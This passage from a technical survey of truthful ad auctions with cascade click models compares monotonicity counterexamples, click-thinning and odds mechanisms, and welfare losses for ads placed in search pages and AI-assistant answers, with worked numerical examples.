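The two are equal at u = 0.5. When advertiser 3 raises its bid from 0.4 to 0.6, its restricted clicks rise by 0.1 but its actual clicks fall by about 0.1. The restricted rate is nearly right for the first arrangement but much too high for the second, because it counts all of advertiser 3's standalone rate of 0.6 even though only 64 percent of readers reach its ad. The second arrangement also produces less welfare than the first, 0.742 compared with 0.852 at u = 0.6.

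Jiang and colleagues checked all 34 possible matchings, and the best one is unique at both bids, so tie-breaking does not explain the result. They point out that their example does not show that the approximate algorithm of Balseiro and colleagues is non-monotone, and whether that algorithm is monotone remains an open question.

On 12,000 small random auctions, exact maximisation of restricted welfare averaged at least 95 percent of the best welfare in every setting, and its worst result was 76 percent. A rule can choose a page with close to the best welfare for almost every set of bids and still fail to be monotone, because monotonicity depends on how the page changes when a bid changes.

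### Rounded continuation probabilities

Rounding can cause the same problem even when the formula for welfare is otherwise correct. For example, Gatti and colleagues designed an approximation algorithm for the model in which the continuation probability depends on both the ad a user has just seen and the one below it. The algorithm rounds each continuation probability up to a power of a number slightly below 1, which leaves few enough distinct cases for it to run in polynomial time.

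Suppose the algorithm rounds to powers of 0.9. The following instance is modelled on theirs, with numbers filled in. It has three slots with position factors 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and ad 1 is so valuable that it always comes first.

- If the page is 1, 3, 2, the probabilities of continuing from ad 1 to ad 3 and from ad 3 to ad 2 are both 0.9, and rounding does not change them.
- If the page is 1, 2, 4, the probability of continuing from ad 1 to ad 2 is 0.663. The algorithm rounds this up to 0.9³ = 0.729.

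Ads 3 and 4 are each worth 1 per look, and ad 2 is worth x. The probability of continuing from ad 2 to ad 4 is also 0.9, and readers never continue between any other pair.

The algorithm switches from the first page to the second when x passes about 6.54. Counting the position factor, it calculates that the probability of a reader seeing ad 2 rises from 0.405 to 0.437, but the probability actually falls to 0.398. Finer rounding makes the drop smaller, but even a small drop violates monotonicity, so no payments can make truthful bidding exactly dominant under this rule.

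### Showing every ad in a fixed order

*Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies ads inside an AI assistant's answer, where the order of the passages is fixed before bidding starts. Each passage can hold one ad, and users follow the first-click cascade. The auctioneer chooses which ads go with which passages but cannot reorder the passages to put the most valuable ads first.

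One of their auctions chooses the matching that maximises

Σ v × odds / (1 + Σ odds),

which is the welfare of a page with multinomial logit users. The auctioneer then omits some of the chosen ads at random, with probabilities that bring the cascade's click rates into line with the formula.

Liu and colleagues show that an auction breaks monotonicity if it skips the omissions and shows every ad it has chosen. Their example has three passages and a limit of two ads. In their tests, however, skipping the omissions gave higher average welfare than the auction with omissions in every setting with more than one ad.

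| Ad | Passage | Standalone click rate, p | Odds | Value per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 3/7 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | x |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

When A raises its bid from 1.07 to 1.08, the formula switches from selecting A and C to selecting A and B, with the change at 1.075. A stays in passage 2, but C is in the passage below it and B is in the passage above. With C, A comes first and its click rate is 0.8. With B, 30 percent of readers click on B and leave before reaching A, so A's click rate falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

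A's logit click rate is 4/14 = 0.286 when it appears with C, whose odds are 9, and 14/19 = 0.737 when it appears with B, whose odds are small. Logit users compare all the ads at once, so a strong rival reduces A's clicks wherever that rival appears, whereas in a cascade a rival below A doesn't affect A's clicks.

As x rises, an auctioneer that exactly maximised cascade welfare with the passages in this order would choose the same two pairs in the opposite order. The pair B and C is worth 1.23, A and B 0.6 + 0.56x, and A and C 0.18 + 0.8x. The auctioneer would therefore choose B and C until x reaches 1.125, then A and B until 1.75, and then A and C. A's click rate would rise from 0 to 0.56 and then to 0.8.

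### Two causes

If a rule chooses from a fixed set of pages and exactly maximises the sum of value per click times some click figure, it is monotone in that figure. The two inequalities prove this whether or not the figure describes real users. The four main counterexamples fall into two kinds, depending on how their figures compare with the clicks each bidder actually gets.

| Rule | Bidder's clicks in the sum maximised | Clicks delivered |
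|---|---|---|
| Ignore continuation probabilities | 0.10 → 0.12 | 0.081 → 0.060 |
| Maximise restricted welfare | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.486 → 0.3825 |
| Maximise the odds formula and show every ad | 0.286 → 0.737 | 0.80 → 0.56 |
| Keep all ads but the last in order of p × v | 0.50 → 0.425 | 0.50 → 0.425 |

In the first three rows, the rule maximises a sum in which the bidder's clicks rise with the bid, but the sum does not measure the clicks delivered. Monotonicity would still hold if the sum were wrong by the same factor on every page, because a constant factor for each bidder acts like a weight. Here the factor changes with the page. Restricted welfare overstates advertiser 3's clicks by 3 percent in one arrangement and by 57 percent in the other, and the rule moves to the arrangement with the larger overstatement.

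In the last row, the two columns agree because the rule maximises actual welfare. The rule still fails monotonicity because the set of allowed pages depends on the bids. When a's bid rises, the page b, a, d is still the best, but the rule no longer allows it.

The advertisers in these examples stay on the page when they raise their bids, and ad 4 in Gatti and Rocco's instance moves up a slot. An auctioneer that checked only that a higher bid never removed an ad from the page or moved it to a lower slot would miss all of these failures except the one caused by the p × v order, where ad a drops from slot 2 to slot 3.

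A rule with either defect can still be monotone. A reserve price, for example, makes the set of pages depend on the bids without breaking monotonicity. But each such rule needs its own proof.

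## Which approximate auctions stay truthful, and what do they cost?

An auctioneer that cannot find the best page in time can still use pivot payments if it picks the best page from a smaller set fixed before the bidding. It loses the welfare that the excluded pages would have added. Most of the auctions below work this way, though some fix a set of lotteries over pages.

### Stopping the colour-coded search early

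Farina and Gatti's colour-coded search, which considers only pages without two ads of the same colour, stays truthful if the auctioneer decides in advance to run fewer rounds.

With ten slots and 1,000 ads, the full search of about 15,000 rounds took half a second on a laptop. A search of 2,000 rounds took a tenth of that time and reached 99.7 percent of the best welfare on average, although it has only about a 52 percent chance of covering the best page. With K slots, the search guarantees only 1/K of the best welfare, because the valuable ads could all share a colour in every round, and the page could then show only one of them.

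Farina and Gatti wrote in 2016 that an auctioneer could stop the search at a deadline without affecting truthfulness. Their 2017 paper adds that the auctioneer must allot each round the time that the slowest possible round would take, and wait if a round finishes early. Otherwise the bids could influence how long a round takes, and so how many rounds fit before the deadline and which pages the search covers.

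### Fixing the order of the ads

With position factors, no single order is best for processing the ads. Under Farina and Gatti's sorted-ads rule, the auctioneer therefore lists all the ads in some order before the bidding and allows only pages that follow it. A dynamic program then works through the list from the end, deciding for each ad and slot whether to use the ad or skip it, which takes about N × K steps for N ads and K slots. The auctioneer can repeat this for several lists and keep the best page overall.

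The list must not depend on the bids, or the rule could lose monotonicity in the same way as Gatti and Rocco's. This rules out sorting by p × v / (1 − c), which gives the ideal order when there are no position factors. Random lists and lists sorted by continuation probability are safe.

In the running example, with D's value at 4.5 and no position factors, the best page is B, C, D, with a welfare of 4.595. Suppose the auctioneer's list is D, A, B, C. Any page with D must then put it on top, where every reader clicks it, so the rule shows D for a welfare of 4.5. D's advertiser pays 2.475, the welfare of the page A, B, C. Listing the ads in decreasing order of c gives B, C, A, D, which allows the best page.

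A bad list can lose up to half the welfare. Suppose ad H is worth 100 per click and 1 percent of the readers who see it click, while ad L is worth 1 per click and every reader who sees it clicks. Each ad is then worth 1 per view. With H on top, the 99 percent of readers who don't click it go on to L, so the page is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 per reader, but a list that starts with L allows only pages worth 1.

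Farina and Gatti prove that no list does worse than this factor of 2 if the position factors fall by the same proportion from each slot to the next or do not fall at all. In these cases, the worst list is the reverse of the ideal order, and it still keeps half the welfare. For other position factors, the factor of 2 is a conjecture. They searched for counterexamples with an optimiser and found none. For up to four slots, the search ruled out factors worse than 2.1. With five slots, it did so only for lists in decreasing order of c, and with six slots, it ruled out only factors worse than 3 for such lists.

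The average results are much better than the guarantees. These figures are for ten slots and 1,000 ads.

| Rule | Rounds or lists | Average share of best welfare | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-coded | about 15,000 | over 99.9% | 0.5 s |
| Colour-coded | 2,000 | 99.7% | 0.05 s |
| Sorted-ads | 2,000 random lists | 99.0% | 0.005 s |

Farina and Gatti drew the bids from distributions fitted to Yahoo data and estimated the position factors from the same data. The data did not include which ads had appeared together, so they drew the continuation probabilities at random between 0 and 1. The accuracy figures therefore depend on simulated placement externalities.

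The reported times are also too short for a truthful auction, because the tests pruned the ads before each search, and a truthful auction has to skip that step because it depends on the bids. Skipping it cannot lower welfare, because with the same colours or lists, a search over all the ads covers every page that a search over the pruned set covers. Pruning left about 58 of the 1,000 ads, so searches without it should take roughly 17 times as long, or about a tenth of a second for sorted-ads.

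### Sampling a range of click rates

Neither auction extends to ads inside AI-generated text, where each pair of ad and position has its own standalone click rate. Jiang and colleagues point out that the cascade with position factors cannot represent even two ads that each get half the clicks in one position and none in the other. An auctioneer could treat each pair as a separate ad, but Liu and colleagues note that the page might then show the same advertiser twice.

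Balseiro and colleagues have a truthful rule for this setting. Suppose there are m positions.

1. Before the bidding, the auctioneer sorts the pairs into buckets by standalone click rate. The first bucket holds rates above 1/2, the next holds rates between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. The last bucket holds every rate up to 1/(2m), which makes log₂(4m) buckets.
2. It picks one bucket at random, each with the same probability.
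3. It goes through that bucket's pairs in decreasing order of v × p, and accepts a pair if the advertiser and the position are both still free. It stops after 2 ads in the first bucket, 4 in the next, and so on, up to m.
4. It shows the ads in the order in which it accepted them.

This rule does not maximise anything exactly, so it needs its own monotonicity proof. If an advertiser raises its bid, its pairs move up the list but stay in the same order. The rule therefore accepts the advertiser at least as early as before, when at least as many positions are free. The ad gets a position with at least as high a standalone click rate, and no additional ads appear above it.

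The guarantee is weak. If lost readers are ignored, the greedy choice gets at least half of the best total. The cascade can reduce that by a factor of up to 14, so the rule gets at least 1/28 of the best welfare available in its bucket. Picking the bucket at random divides the guarantee by another factor of log₂(4m). With eight positions there are five buckets, so the guarantee is 1/140 of the best welfare.

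The rule does much better if every click rate is at most 1/(2m), which is 5 percent for ten positions. All the pairs then fall into the last bucket, and the auctioneer can always use that bucket because the click rates are public. The standalone rates on a page add up to at most 1/2, so at least half of the readers reach every ad. Combined with the greedy rule's factor of 2, this guarantees a quarter of the best welfare without randomness.

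For general click rates, Balseiro and colleagues' rule based on restricted welfare guarantees nearly a quarter of the optimal welfare but may not be monotone. They left open whether a fast monotone rule could guarantee any constant fraction. In October 2026, two groups independently showed that one can.

### Click thinning

Liu and colleagues consider auctions that cannot reorder the text. They leave out ads at random, dropping earlier ads more often, so that an ad's clicks no longer depend on its place in the order. This method, which they call click thinning, requires that leaving out one ad does not change the standalone click rates of the others.

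After selecting ads and positions, the auctioneer decides separately for each ad whether to keep it.

1. For each selected ad, let S be the sum of its own standalone click rate and those of all selected ads after it. The auctioneer keeps the ad with probability 1 / (1 + S).
2. A reader who gets as far as this ad's position clicks there with probability p / (1 + S), because the ad has to be present. The reader goes on with probability (1 + S − p) / (1 + S).
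3. For the next selected ad, the sum is S − p. The numerator in step 2 is therefore the next ad's denominator, and when we multiply these probabilities down the page, almost everything cancels. The share of readers who reach an ad is (1 + S) / (1 + total), where the total covers all selected ads.
4. Multiplying this share by p / (1 + S) gives the ad's click rate, p / (1 + total).

The result does not depend on the ad's place in the order. Suppose two ads each have p = 1/2. The auctioneer keeps the first with probability 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2 and the second with probability 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

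| Ads shown | Probability | First ad's click rate | Second ad's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second only | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Without thinning, the click rates would be 1/2 and 1/4. Thinning lowers the first ad's rate to match the second's, which removes a third of the total clicks.

The auctioneer can now write the welfare of any selection as

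Σ vp / (1 + Σ p).

This is the welfare formula for multinomial logit users with p in place of the odds, so the same linear program finds the best selection exactly. A limit of K ads adds one linear constraint. Each selection has a single lottery, which depends only on public click rates. The set of lotteries therefore does not depend on the bids, so pivot payments make the auction truthful in expectation.

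For example, suppose an assistant's answer about running shoes has a product comparison followed by a note on delivery. A click is worth 4 to a shoe brand and 3 to a courier, with these standalone click rates, taken from an example in the paper.

| Advertiser | Value per click | Rate in the comparison | Rate in the delivery note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe brand | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Courier | 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

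The best page puts the shoe brand in the comparison and the courier in the delivery note, for a welfare of 3.2 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 3.74. Click thinning selects the same pairs but keeps the shoe ad with probability 1/2.7 = 0.37 and the courier's ad with probability 1/1.9 = 0.53. This gives click rates of 0.296 for the shoe ad and 0.333 for the courier's, and a welfare of 5.9/2.7 = 2.19.

Without the shoe brand, the courier alone would be worth 2.7/1.9 = 1.42, instead of the 1 it gets now. The shoe brand therefore owes 0.42 per search, or 1.42 per click, and the courier owes 1.78 per click. Advertisers pay only for clicks and never more than they bid, so a truthful advertiser cannot lose money, even on an unlucky draw.

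### Why thinning keeps half the welfare

Let r be the welfare of the best thinned selection. No page, in any order, has welfare above 2r. The following argument slightly simplifies the proof by Liu and colleagues.

1. On the best page, consider only the ads worth more than r per click. They are also an allowed selection, so their thinned welfare is at most r. In symbols, Σ vp ≤ r × (1 + Σ p).
2. Rearranging gives Σ p(v − r) ≤ r. The excess value of these ads above r, counted as if every reader saw them, is at most r.
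3. Each reader on the best page clicks at most one ad. The click is worth at most r plus that ad's excess, if it has one. Averaged over readers, the first part is at most r, and so is the second.

In the shoe example, r is 2.19 and both ads are worth more than that. Their weighted excess over r is 0.8 × 1.81 + 0.9 × 0.81, which equals r up to rounding, so the limit is 4.37, compared with 3.74 for the best page.

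### Using odds to keep more ads

This version of thinning loses clicks even when there is nothing to correct. An ad alone on the page, with p = 0.8, takes no clicks from other ads, but the auctioneer still shows it only 56 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues therefore work out how many clicks thinning can preserve if each ad's click rate must be achievable in every order. When an ad comes last, every reader who reaches it either clicks on it or clicks on nothing, and at most a fraction p of them click. An ad's click rate divided by the share of readers who click on nothing is therefore at most p / (1 − p), the ad's odds. The odds mechanism sets this ratio to its limit for every ad.

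Each selected ad's click rate is then its odds divided by 1 plus the sum of the selected ads' odds, as for logit users. The last ad on the page always appears. With two ads at p = 1/2, the odds are 1 each, so the auctioneer keeps the first with probability 2/3 and always keeps the second. Each ad has a click rate of 1/3, up from 1/4. Ads that every reader would click have infinite odds, and the auctioneer considers showing each of them alone.

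Raising the click rates of the selected ads never lowers the maximum welfare, because every ad in the best selection is worth at least r per click. If one were worth less, removing it would raise the average.

In the shoe example, the odds are 4 for the shoe brand in the comparison and 9 for the courier in the delivery note. Showing both ads would be worth (16 + 27)/14 = 3.07, while showing the shoe ad alone is worth 3.2. The auctioneer therefore shows only the shoe ad and charges 3.375 per click.

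If d is the largest standalone click rate and K the largest number of ads, the odds mechanism has a factor of

2 − (1 − d)^(K − 1).

The proof tightens two steps of the earlier one. The first part of the limit, r, now counts only for readers who click on something. The excess also shrinks, because p is the odds times 1 − p. With one ad, the factor is 1, so the auction is optimal. With four ads, the auction guarantees 94 percent of the best welfare if no click rate exceeds 2 percent, 79 percent if none exceeds 10 percent, and just over 50 percent if none exceeds 80 percent.

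### What a fixed order costs

No rule that keeps the positions in a fixed order can have a smaller factor, even if it ignores incentives and has unlimited computing time. In an example with four positions, each of the first three suits one ad worth 1 per click with a click rate of 0.5. The last position suits only ad H, worth 100 per click with a click rate of 0.01.

A click on one of the first three ads is worth 1, and a reader who reaches H is worth an average of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Every page that includes H is therefore worth exactly 1, whichever other ads it shows, and pages without H are worth less. If the auctioneer could move H to the top, the page would be worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.875 ≈ 1.87. The formula gives 2 − 0.5³ = 1.875, and Liu and colleagues show that the ratio between the two page values approaches this figure as H's clicks become rarer and more valuable.

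The odds mechanism can still do worse than a fixed order allows. If H's position came first, an auctioneer could show all four ads and get 1.87 without moving any of them. The odds mechanism would get only 1, because it limits H's clicks to the level H would have in last place.

As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest that the auctioneer add a few ordinary pages, with no ads left out, to its set of lotteries before the bidding. Incentives are unaffected because the set still does not depend on the bids, and welfare cannot fall. They add the page with the highest total click rate, which in this example recovers the full 1.87. For the two ads with p = 1/2, each worth 1 per click, the same addition raises welfare from 2/3 to 3/4.

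Ordinary VCG payments work when the auctioneer can find the exact best page for a fixed order. This is possible when the limit on ads is small, or when each ad fits only one position and no two ads share a position. Liu and colleagues leave the complexity of the general case open.

### Choosing which ad comes last

Jiang and colleagues assume, as Balseiro and colleagues do, that the auctioneer controls the order in which readers see the ads. Their auction selects ads and positions and designates one ad to appear last. It always keeps that ad and thins the others, with the designated ad left out of the sums. An ad's click rate is then

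p / (1 + total − p of the last ad).

No lottery that fixes the last ad in advance can scale all the click rates by a larger common factor. Whatever the bids are, the best choice for last place is the selected ad with the highest standalone click rate. That ad would take the most readers from the others if it came earlier, and putting it last removes the largest term from the denominator.

In the shoe example, the courier has the higher rate and goes last. The shoe ad appears with probability 1/1.8 = 0.56, and welfare is 5.9/1.8 = 3.28, slightly more than the odds mechanism's 3.2. If the delivery note had to come first, the pair's welfare would fall to 5.9/1.9 = 3.11, and the auctioneer would do better to show the shoe ad alone. Control over the order therefore adds 0.08 to welfare here.

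| Auction | Shoe brand's click rate | Courier's click rate | Welfare | Share of best | Prices per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact VCG | 0.8 | 0.18 | 3.74 | 100% | 2.70 and 0 |
| Click thinning | 0.296 | 0.333 | 2.19 | 58% | 1.42 and 1.78 |
| Odds | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 86% | 3.375, courier not shown |
| Designated last | 0.444 | 0.5 | 3.28 | 88% | 2.70 and 2.84 |

The advantage over the odds mechanism does not hold in every case. If all the selected ads have the same click rate, the two auctions give them identical clicks. If the rates differ, the odds mechanism favours the ads with the highest rates more strongly than the other auction does.

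Finding the best selection is again a ratio problem, which the auctioneer can solve with one linear program for each choice of the last ad and its position. The approximation factor is 2, since the designated-last lottery never does worse than basic click thinning, and this factor is tight for this set of lotteries. For example, when ad H competes with many ads that are worth 1 per click and rarely clicked, the best page has H on top and yields nearly 1 from H and nearly 1 more from the others. The lottery scales all of them down by the same factor and yields 1.

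The factor of 2 is a limit of these particular lotteries, and Jiang and colleagues give a small example of a better one. If the auctioneer always shows both of two ads with p = 1/2, in random order, each has a click rate of 3/8, compared with 1/3 under either of the better thinning auctions. They do not know whether an auctioneer could choose quickly and exactly among lotteries that randomise the last ad, or whether any fast truthful auction can guarantee more than half.

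### How much welfare is lost in tests

Both groups tested their auctions on small synthetic instances where they could calculate the best page. Liu and colleagues generated 144 auctions with four advertisers and four positions. The values per click were 0.25, 1, 4 or 16, and the limit on ads was one, two or four. Click rates went up to 0.1 in half of the instances and up to 0.8 in the other half. The table gives average welfare as a share of the welfare of the best page in any order.

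| Highest click rate | Ads allowed | Best single ad | Basic thinning | Odds | Odds plus one fixed page | Odds selection, all ads shown | Best total of v × p, all ads shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 79.5% | 90.5% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 72.1% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 83.0% | 64.3% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 87.4% | 62.6% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 64.2% |

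The rules in the last two columns have no incentive guarantees. The one that shows the whole odds selection is known not to be monotone, and it beats the plain odds mechanism by 2 to 6 percentage points. The rule in the last column ignores the readers that ads drive away. It loses little welfare when click rates are low, but with high rates and four ads it loses more than a third, far more than the odds mechanism loses by being truthful.

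Basic thinning performs worse than showing a single ad when click rates are high, so its guarantee of half the welfare is a poor guide to its usefulness. The odds mechanism's worst individual result was 64 percent.

The tests also measured separately the welfare lost to the fixed order and to the lotteries. With two or four ads allowed, the best page in the fixed order had on average 97 to 99 percent of the welfare of the best page in any order. The odds mechanism had 91 to 97 percent of the welfare of the best fixed-order page. In these instances, most of the loss came from the lotteries' limits on earlier ads, and little from the order of the text.

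Jiang and colleagues compared their auction with two other rules on the same 12,000 random auctions they used to test restricted welfare. These are the averages for four advertisers, four positions and up to four ads. With six advertisers and up to three ads, every average was within four points of these.

| Click rates | Designated last | Random bucket | Exact restricted welfare (not monotone) |
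|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 0.2 | 84.8% | 35.1% | 100.0% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 92.6% | 44.7% | 95.6% |
| Mostly low, some high | 86.6% | 45.7% | 96.7% |

The designated-last lottery falls furthest behind the non-monotone rule when click rates are low, even though ads then take few readers from one another. If four ads each have p = 0.1, showing them all gives click rates of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.073, while the lottery gives each ad 0.077. If the first ad is by far the most valuable, it loses 23 percent of its clicks under the lottery. With p = 0.02, it would lose about 6 percent.

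The random bucket rule does poorly because it often picks an empty bucket. With four positions there are four buckets, and when all click rates are below 1/8, three of them are empty, so the auctioneer shows a blank page three times out of four. Liu and colleagues tried the rule with the empty buckets removed, which keeps it truthful because the click rates are public. On instances with rates of up to 0.1, its average rose from 24.7 to 98.8 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for the odds mechanism. With rates of up to 0.8, it rose only from 40.3 to 44.1 percent, well below the odds mechanism's 91.6 percent. The modified rule needs control over the order of the ads, but it looks like the better auction for the low click rates typical of ads.

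Neither group used instances from real auctions or could measure the loss on large instances. For 200 advertisers, 20 positions and up to eight ads with low click rates, Jiang and colleagues could only establish that their auction achieved, on average, between 54 and 80 percent of the best possible welfare. At that size, selecting the ads took a median of about half a second, and the slowest run including payments took 5.3 seconds.

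When there are few positions, an approximation may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues compared the odds mechanism with an exact dynamic program that can reorder the ads. With four positions and up to two ads, the exact program was faster, taking 5 milliseconds to the odds mechanism's 6. With twelve positions and up to four ads, the exact program took 747 milliseconds plus 2.8 seconds for the payments, while the odds mechanism took 24 milliseconds plus 112 milliseconds for the payments.

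### What truthfulness in expectation gives up

The colour-coded search, the sorted-ads rule and the bucket rule also use randomness, but each is an ordinary DSIC auction once the auctioneer has drawn the colours, lists or bucket, so an advertiser who knew the draw would still bid truthfully. The thinning auctions are truthful only on average over the auctioneer's draws.

In the shoe example with basic thinning, suppose the auctioneer draws a number between 0 and 1 for the shoe ad and keeps the ad if the number is below its retention probability. A truthful bid of 4 gives a retention probability of 0.37. If the brand bids 7, the auctioneer selects the shoe ad alone, with a retention probability of 0.56 and a price of 3.20 per click. If the brand knew that the number was 0.5, it would bid 7 and gain 0.8 × (4 − 3.20) = 0.64, because a truthful bid would leave its ad off the page. Without that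 knowledge, bidding 7 lowers its average surplus from 0.76 to 0.36.

The auctioneer therefore has to keep the draws secret and unpredictable. Beyond that, advertisers give up little, because clicks are already random in any pay-per-click auction, and a thinned ad looks to them like one with a lower click rate.

But the auctioneer may be tempted to skip the draws, because once it has set the prices per click, showing every selected ad brings more clicks at those prices. In the shoe example, it would earn 0.8 × 1.42 + 0.18 × 1.78 = 1.46 per search instead of 1.01. An advertiser sees only whether its own ad appeared, so it would need records from many searches to notice. If the auctioneer skips the draws, the advertisers' clicks no longer match the formula, and truthful bidding may stop being their best choice.

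## What if the click model is wrong or privately known?

All the auctions above use the click rate of every ad on every page the auctioneer might show, and their proofs assume that these rates are correct. In practice the auctioneer has to estimate them, and its model may have the wrong form or the wrong parameters.

### Separable prices for cascade users

If the auctioneer calculates VCG payments from a separable model but its users follow a cascade model, truthful bidding is no longer dominant and a truthful bidder can lose money, as Farina and Gatti proved in 2016. Their example has more ads than slots, and the slots have equal position factors. A click is worth 1 to every advertiser, every user who reaches an ad clicks on it, and no user reads past the first ad.

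1. The separable model predicts a certain click in every slot, so the auctioneer believes that each ad it shows displaces another ad worth 1.
2. It therefore charges every ad on the page 1 per search.
3. The ad in slot 2 gets no clicks, so its truthful advertiser loses 1 per search. A bid of zero would have cost nothing.

The loss disappears if the auctioneer charges per click, because an advertiser whose ad gets no clicks pays nothing. Farina and Gatti showed in 2017 that, with per-click prices, truthful bidding by everyone is an equilibrium as long as nobody bids above their value. An advertiser that moves down the page by bidding less loses at least as large a share of its clicks as the separable model predicts, because the ads that overtake it also drive away some of its readers. So a lower bid that is unprofitable under the model is also unprofitable in reality.

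An advertiser can still profit by bidding above its value. Suppose there are as many slots as ads, all with equal position factors, and half of the readers leave after each ad. The auctioneer thinks the slots are equally good, and every ad gets one, so it charges nothing. But the top slot gets twice as many readers as the next one, so each advertiser wants to outbid the others for it. Bids rise without limit and there is no equilibrium.

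In both examples all ads have the same continuation probability, so better position factors would have solved the problem. If half the remaining readers leave after each ad, position factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 describe the cascade exactly, and VCG payments based on them keep truthful bidding dominant. No position factors can do this when some ads drive away more readers than others. The next example, an original calculation, has two slots and two ads.

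| Ad | Value per look, p × v | Continuation probability, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the auctioneer has shown each ad on top equally often, it estimates that the lower slot gets 55 percent as many looks as the upper one. It puts ad 1 first and charges its advertiser 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, which leaves a gain of 1.55. If the advertiser bids low enough to fall behind ad 2, it pays nothing and reaches 90 percent of the readers, for a gain of 1.8. Underbidding is profitable because the average position factor is too low for a slot below ad 2. The low bid also raises welfare from 2.2 to 2.8, since the auctioneer chooses the worse order when bids are truthful.

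### Welfare in equilibrium

Farina and Gatti measure the welfare loss as the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare in equilibrium. If advertisers may bid above their values, this ratio has no upper limit. In one of their examples, ad 1 is worth nothing to its advertiser and drives away every reader, while ad 2 is worth 1 per look. The lower slot has a position factor of 0.5. If ad 1's advertiser bids 4 and ad 2's bids 0, ad 1 takes the top slot and welfare is zero, yet neither advertiser can gain by changing its bid. Ad 2's advertiser would have to pay 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the top slot, which is worth only 1 to it. This equilibrium is not very plausible, because ad 1's advertiser gains nothing by bidding 4.

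Farina and Gatti's result without overbidding is more worrying. Suppose there are again as many slots as ads, with equal position factors, and every look is worth 1. Ad 1 drives away all readers and the other ads almost none. All prices are zero, so ad 1's advertiser can bid its true value and take the top slot for free, if ties go in its favour. The page is then worth 1, but it would be worth almost K, the number of slots, with ad 1 at the bottom. They show that ad 1 takes the top slot in every equilibrium, so with ten slots even the best equilibrium loses about 90 percent of the welfare.

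The auctioneer can also lose all its revenue. When half of the readers leave after each ad, the correct VCG payments charge every advertiser except the last for the readers it drives away, but separable payments are all zero because the separable model doesn't account for those readers.

These are extreme cases, with standalone click rates of 100 percent and ads that drive everyone away. Farina and Gatti also point out that if readers leave only when they click, continuation probabilities are close to 1 for real ads, and the cascade is almost separable. An ad below three others, each with a click rate of 2 percent, still gets 94 percent of the readers. Using the separable model does serious harm only if some ads drive away many more readers than others.

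### The right model with the wrong numbers

An auctioneer that uses the cascade may still have the wrong parameters. An error in an ad's standalone click rate, p, does not affect incentives if the continuation probabilities are correct and the auctioneer charges per click. Suppose the auctioneer estimates p at 0.12 when it is 0.1. It then overstates the ad's clicks by 20 percent on every page, which has the same effect as multiplying the bid by a fixed weight of 1.2. The auctioneer may choose a worse page as a result, but VCG remains truthful.

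An error in an ad's continuation probability changes the predicted clicks of other ads only on pages where they appear below it, so the error does not act as a fixed weight for any bidder. *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (Gatti, Lazaric, Rocco and Trovò) gives an example with two slots and three ads that every reader clicks on.

| Ad | Value per click, v | Estimated c | True c |
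|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | x | 0 | 0 |

The auctioneer puts ad 3, which bids x per click, in the lower slot. It estimates that the page is worth 1 + 0.9x with ad 2 on top and 0.85 + x with ad 1 on top, so it replaces ad 2 with ad 1 when x passes 1.5. It expects this to raise ad 3's click rate from 0.9 to 1, but the rate actually falls to 0.89. Because a higher bid can get ad 3 fewer clicks, the allocation rule is not monotone, and no payments can make truthful bidding dominant.

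Suppose a click on ad 3 is worth 1.6 to its advertiser and the auctioneer calculates VCG payments from its estimates. If the advertiser bids truthfully, it pays 1.00 per click and gains 0.89 × 0.60 = 0.534. If it bids 1.4, it pays 0.944 per click and gains 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.59, about 10 percent more. Overestimating one rival's continuation probability by 12 percent is enough to create this incentive to underbid.

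In the first-click cascade c = 1 − p, so an error in p is also an error in c. Jiang and colleagues tested how much such errors reduce welfare on synthetic auctions with six advertisers, four positions and up to three ads. They multiplied each true click rate by random noise, used each rule to choose a page from the noisy rates, and calculated welfare with the true rates. These are each rule's average share of the best possible welfare over 1,000 auctions, with true click rates between 0 and 0.2.

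| Two thirds of estimates are within a factor of | Designated last | Exact restricted welfare (not monotone) | Random bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 89% | 100% | 39% |
| 1.11 | 88% | 99% | 39% |
| 1.35 | 83% | 94% | 44% |
| 1.65 | 78% | 88% | 47% |

The designated-last auction loses 11 points at the highest noise level, about as much as the non-monotone rule. It loses about as much when most click rates are low and some are high. Its worst result at the highest noise level was 26 percent of the best welfare, although it guarantees 50 percent when the click rates are correct. The random bucket rule improves only because noise puts some ads into buckets that would otherwise be empty.

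The tests assume truthful bids at every noise level. Jiang and colleagues warn that wrong click rates may break truthfulness in expectation, but they did not measure how much an advertiser could gain by lying.

### Asking the advertisers

The auctioneer has no click records for a new ad, and the advertiser may know better how users will react. The auctioneer could therefore ask the advertiser to report the click parameters along with its bid.

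VCG can still work if only p is private and c does not depend on it. The page and the payments depend only on the value per look, p × v, so the advertiser can report this one number and pay per search. Charging per click based on a reported p doesn't work, because an advertiser could report a p five times too high and a v five times too low. Its reported value per look would be unchanged, but the auctioneer would divide its payment by five times as many expected clicks, so the advertiser would pay a fifth of what it owes. An auctioneer that charges per click should therefore use its own estimate of p.

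A private continuation probability is harder to handle. Suppose each of the two advertisers above reports its own c. The calculations below are original.

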